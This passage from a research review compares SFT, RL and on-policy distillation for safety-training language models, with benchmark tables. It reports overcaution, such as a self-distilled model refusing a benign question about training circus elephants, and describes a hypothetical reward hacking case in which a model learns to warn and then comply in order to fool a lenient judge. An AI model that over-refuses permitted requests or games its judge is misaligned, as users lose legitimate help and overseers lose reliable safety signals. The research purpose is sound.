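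Other work on distillation gives mixed support. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) also found that self-distillation did substantially worse off-policy. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), a model taught new facts by on-policy self-distillation reached 89% strict accuracy, compared with 80% for SFT. However, *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) found that fixed responses from the student often worked better than fresh ones when student and teacher wrote very differently, because the teacher gives poor feedback on text unlike its own.

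*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) separately varied the source of the responses, the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate on scientific, medical and arithmetic reasoning. The KL direction affected performance more clearly than the response source did, and the learning rate determined how much the models forgot. But on-policy responses helped models generalise to harder arithmetic problems. None of these four studies offers evidence about harmlessness.

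### Dense feedback in safety training

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared dense and sparse feedback in *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, using safety benchmarks for models that take images and text as input. Their GRPO runs used a reward model that scored safety and helpfulness. In plain self-distillation, the teacher was the same model with a safety constitution in its prompt. Their own method, COPSD, first gives the teacher some SFT so that it keeps its normal style when the constitution is in its prompt.

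The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-4B, and higher numbers are better. The BeaverTails-V figures measure how often judges preferred the trained model to the starting one.

| Training | BeaverTails-V, safety | BeaverTails-V, helpfulness | VLGuard, safety | VLGuard, compliance with safe requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 50.0 | 70.4 | 95.0 |
| GRPO | 63.8 | 50.7 | 95.1 | 51.8 |
| Plain self-distillation | 64.5 | 25.0 | 91.7 | 96.6 |
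| COPSD | 77.8 | 81.3 | 81.1 | 94.8 |
| COPSD plus GRPO's reward | 84.2 | 75.3 | 86.3 | 97.1 |

Plain self-distillation had lower safety scores than GRPO on five of the six benchmarks. Its responses also became short and overcautious. When asked how circuses train elephants, the starting model described the methods and criticised them, but the self-distilled model refused. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the teacher, which wrote shorter and more cautious answers when it had the constitution in its prompt.

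The method in the last row used the same reward model as GRPO and added the teacher's feedback on each token. Compliance with VLGuard's safe requests was 45 points higher than with GRPO, but the safety score was 9 points lower. Dense feedback seems to have reduced both over-refusal and safety here. The teacher had also learned from stronger models' responses, so the density of the feedback was not the only change. On another model, InternVL-3.5-8B, GRPO caused no such over-refusal.

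Feedback on every token helps only if it falls on the tokens that matter. *Dense Supervision but Sparse Guidance*, a study of code generation, found that 45% to 71% of the strongest disagreements between teacher and student fell on text unrelated to the program's logic, such as comments. In safety training, Liu and colleagues found that the teacher's instructions also change its style, which dilutes the feedback about harm. *Denser ≠ Better* found that dense self-distillation caused much more forgetting than GRPO, although both are on-policy.

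### The quality of the judge or teacher

RL trains a model on scores for its responses, while SFT trains it on written examples. Pairing a good scorer with poor examples will therefore make RL look better, and the reverse will favour SFT. In Jia and colleagues' experiment, the choice of SFT dataset could matter far more than the choice between SFT and RL.

The kind of error the judge makes also matters. Suppose it passes every refusal and a random one in ten of the toy model's compliant answers. If a developer filters the model's responses once and trains on what remains, 25% of the training data is harmful. RL is less affected, because compliance still earns much less reward than refusal on average and so keeps becoming less likely.

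Suppose the judge always passes harmful answers that open with a warning, and the model gives such answers 30% of the time. RL rewards these answers as highly as refusals, and the model samples them more often, so training can teach it to warn and then comply. SFT on carefully written refusals avoids this. Similar reward hacking may explain why GRPO did badly in Haldar and colleagues' experiments, although a different loss did well with the same reward model.

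RL can also gain an advantage in the evaluation if the judge resembles the one that supplied its reward. *Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, for example, used related classifiers to compute RL's reward and to grade the final models. A fairer comparison would filter the SFT data with RL's judge and grade both models with a different one.

In distillation, the training signal comes from a teacher instead of a judge. Wen and colleagues found that giving COPSD's teacher five epochs of SFT instead of two cut the student's BeaverTails-V safety score from 77.8 to 55.7, even though the student trained on-policy in both cases. The comparison between OPSA and ThinkSafe doesn't isolate the effect of sampling, because Fu and colleagues also changed the loss and the teacher's instructions.

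Shang and colleagues provide a cleaner example, which concerns whether refusals survive later training. They used SafeLM to teach Llama-3.2-3B. The two models split text into different tokens, so they had to match the teacher's feedback to the student's tokens. After later training on GSM8K, attacks succeeded 11.6% of the time when the method lined up the same stretches of text, 23.6% when it paired tokens by position, and 18.7% with ordinary safety training and no teacher. Both distillation runs used the same teacher and on-policy sampling, but badly matched feedback left the model less safe than ordinary safety training did.
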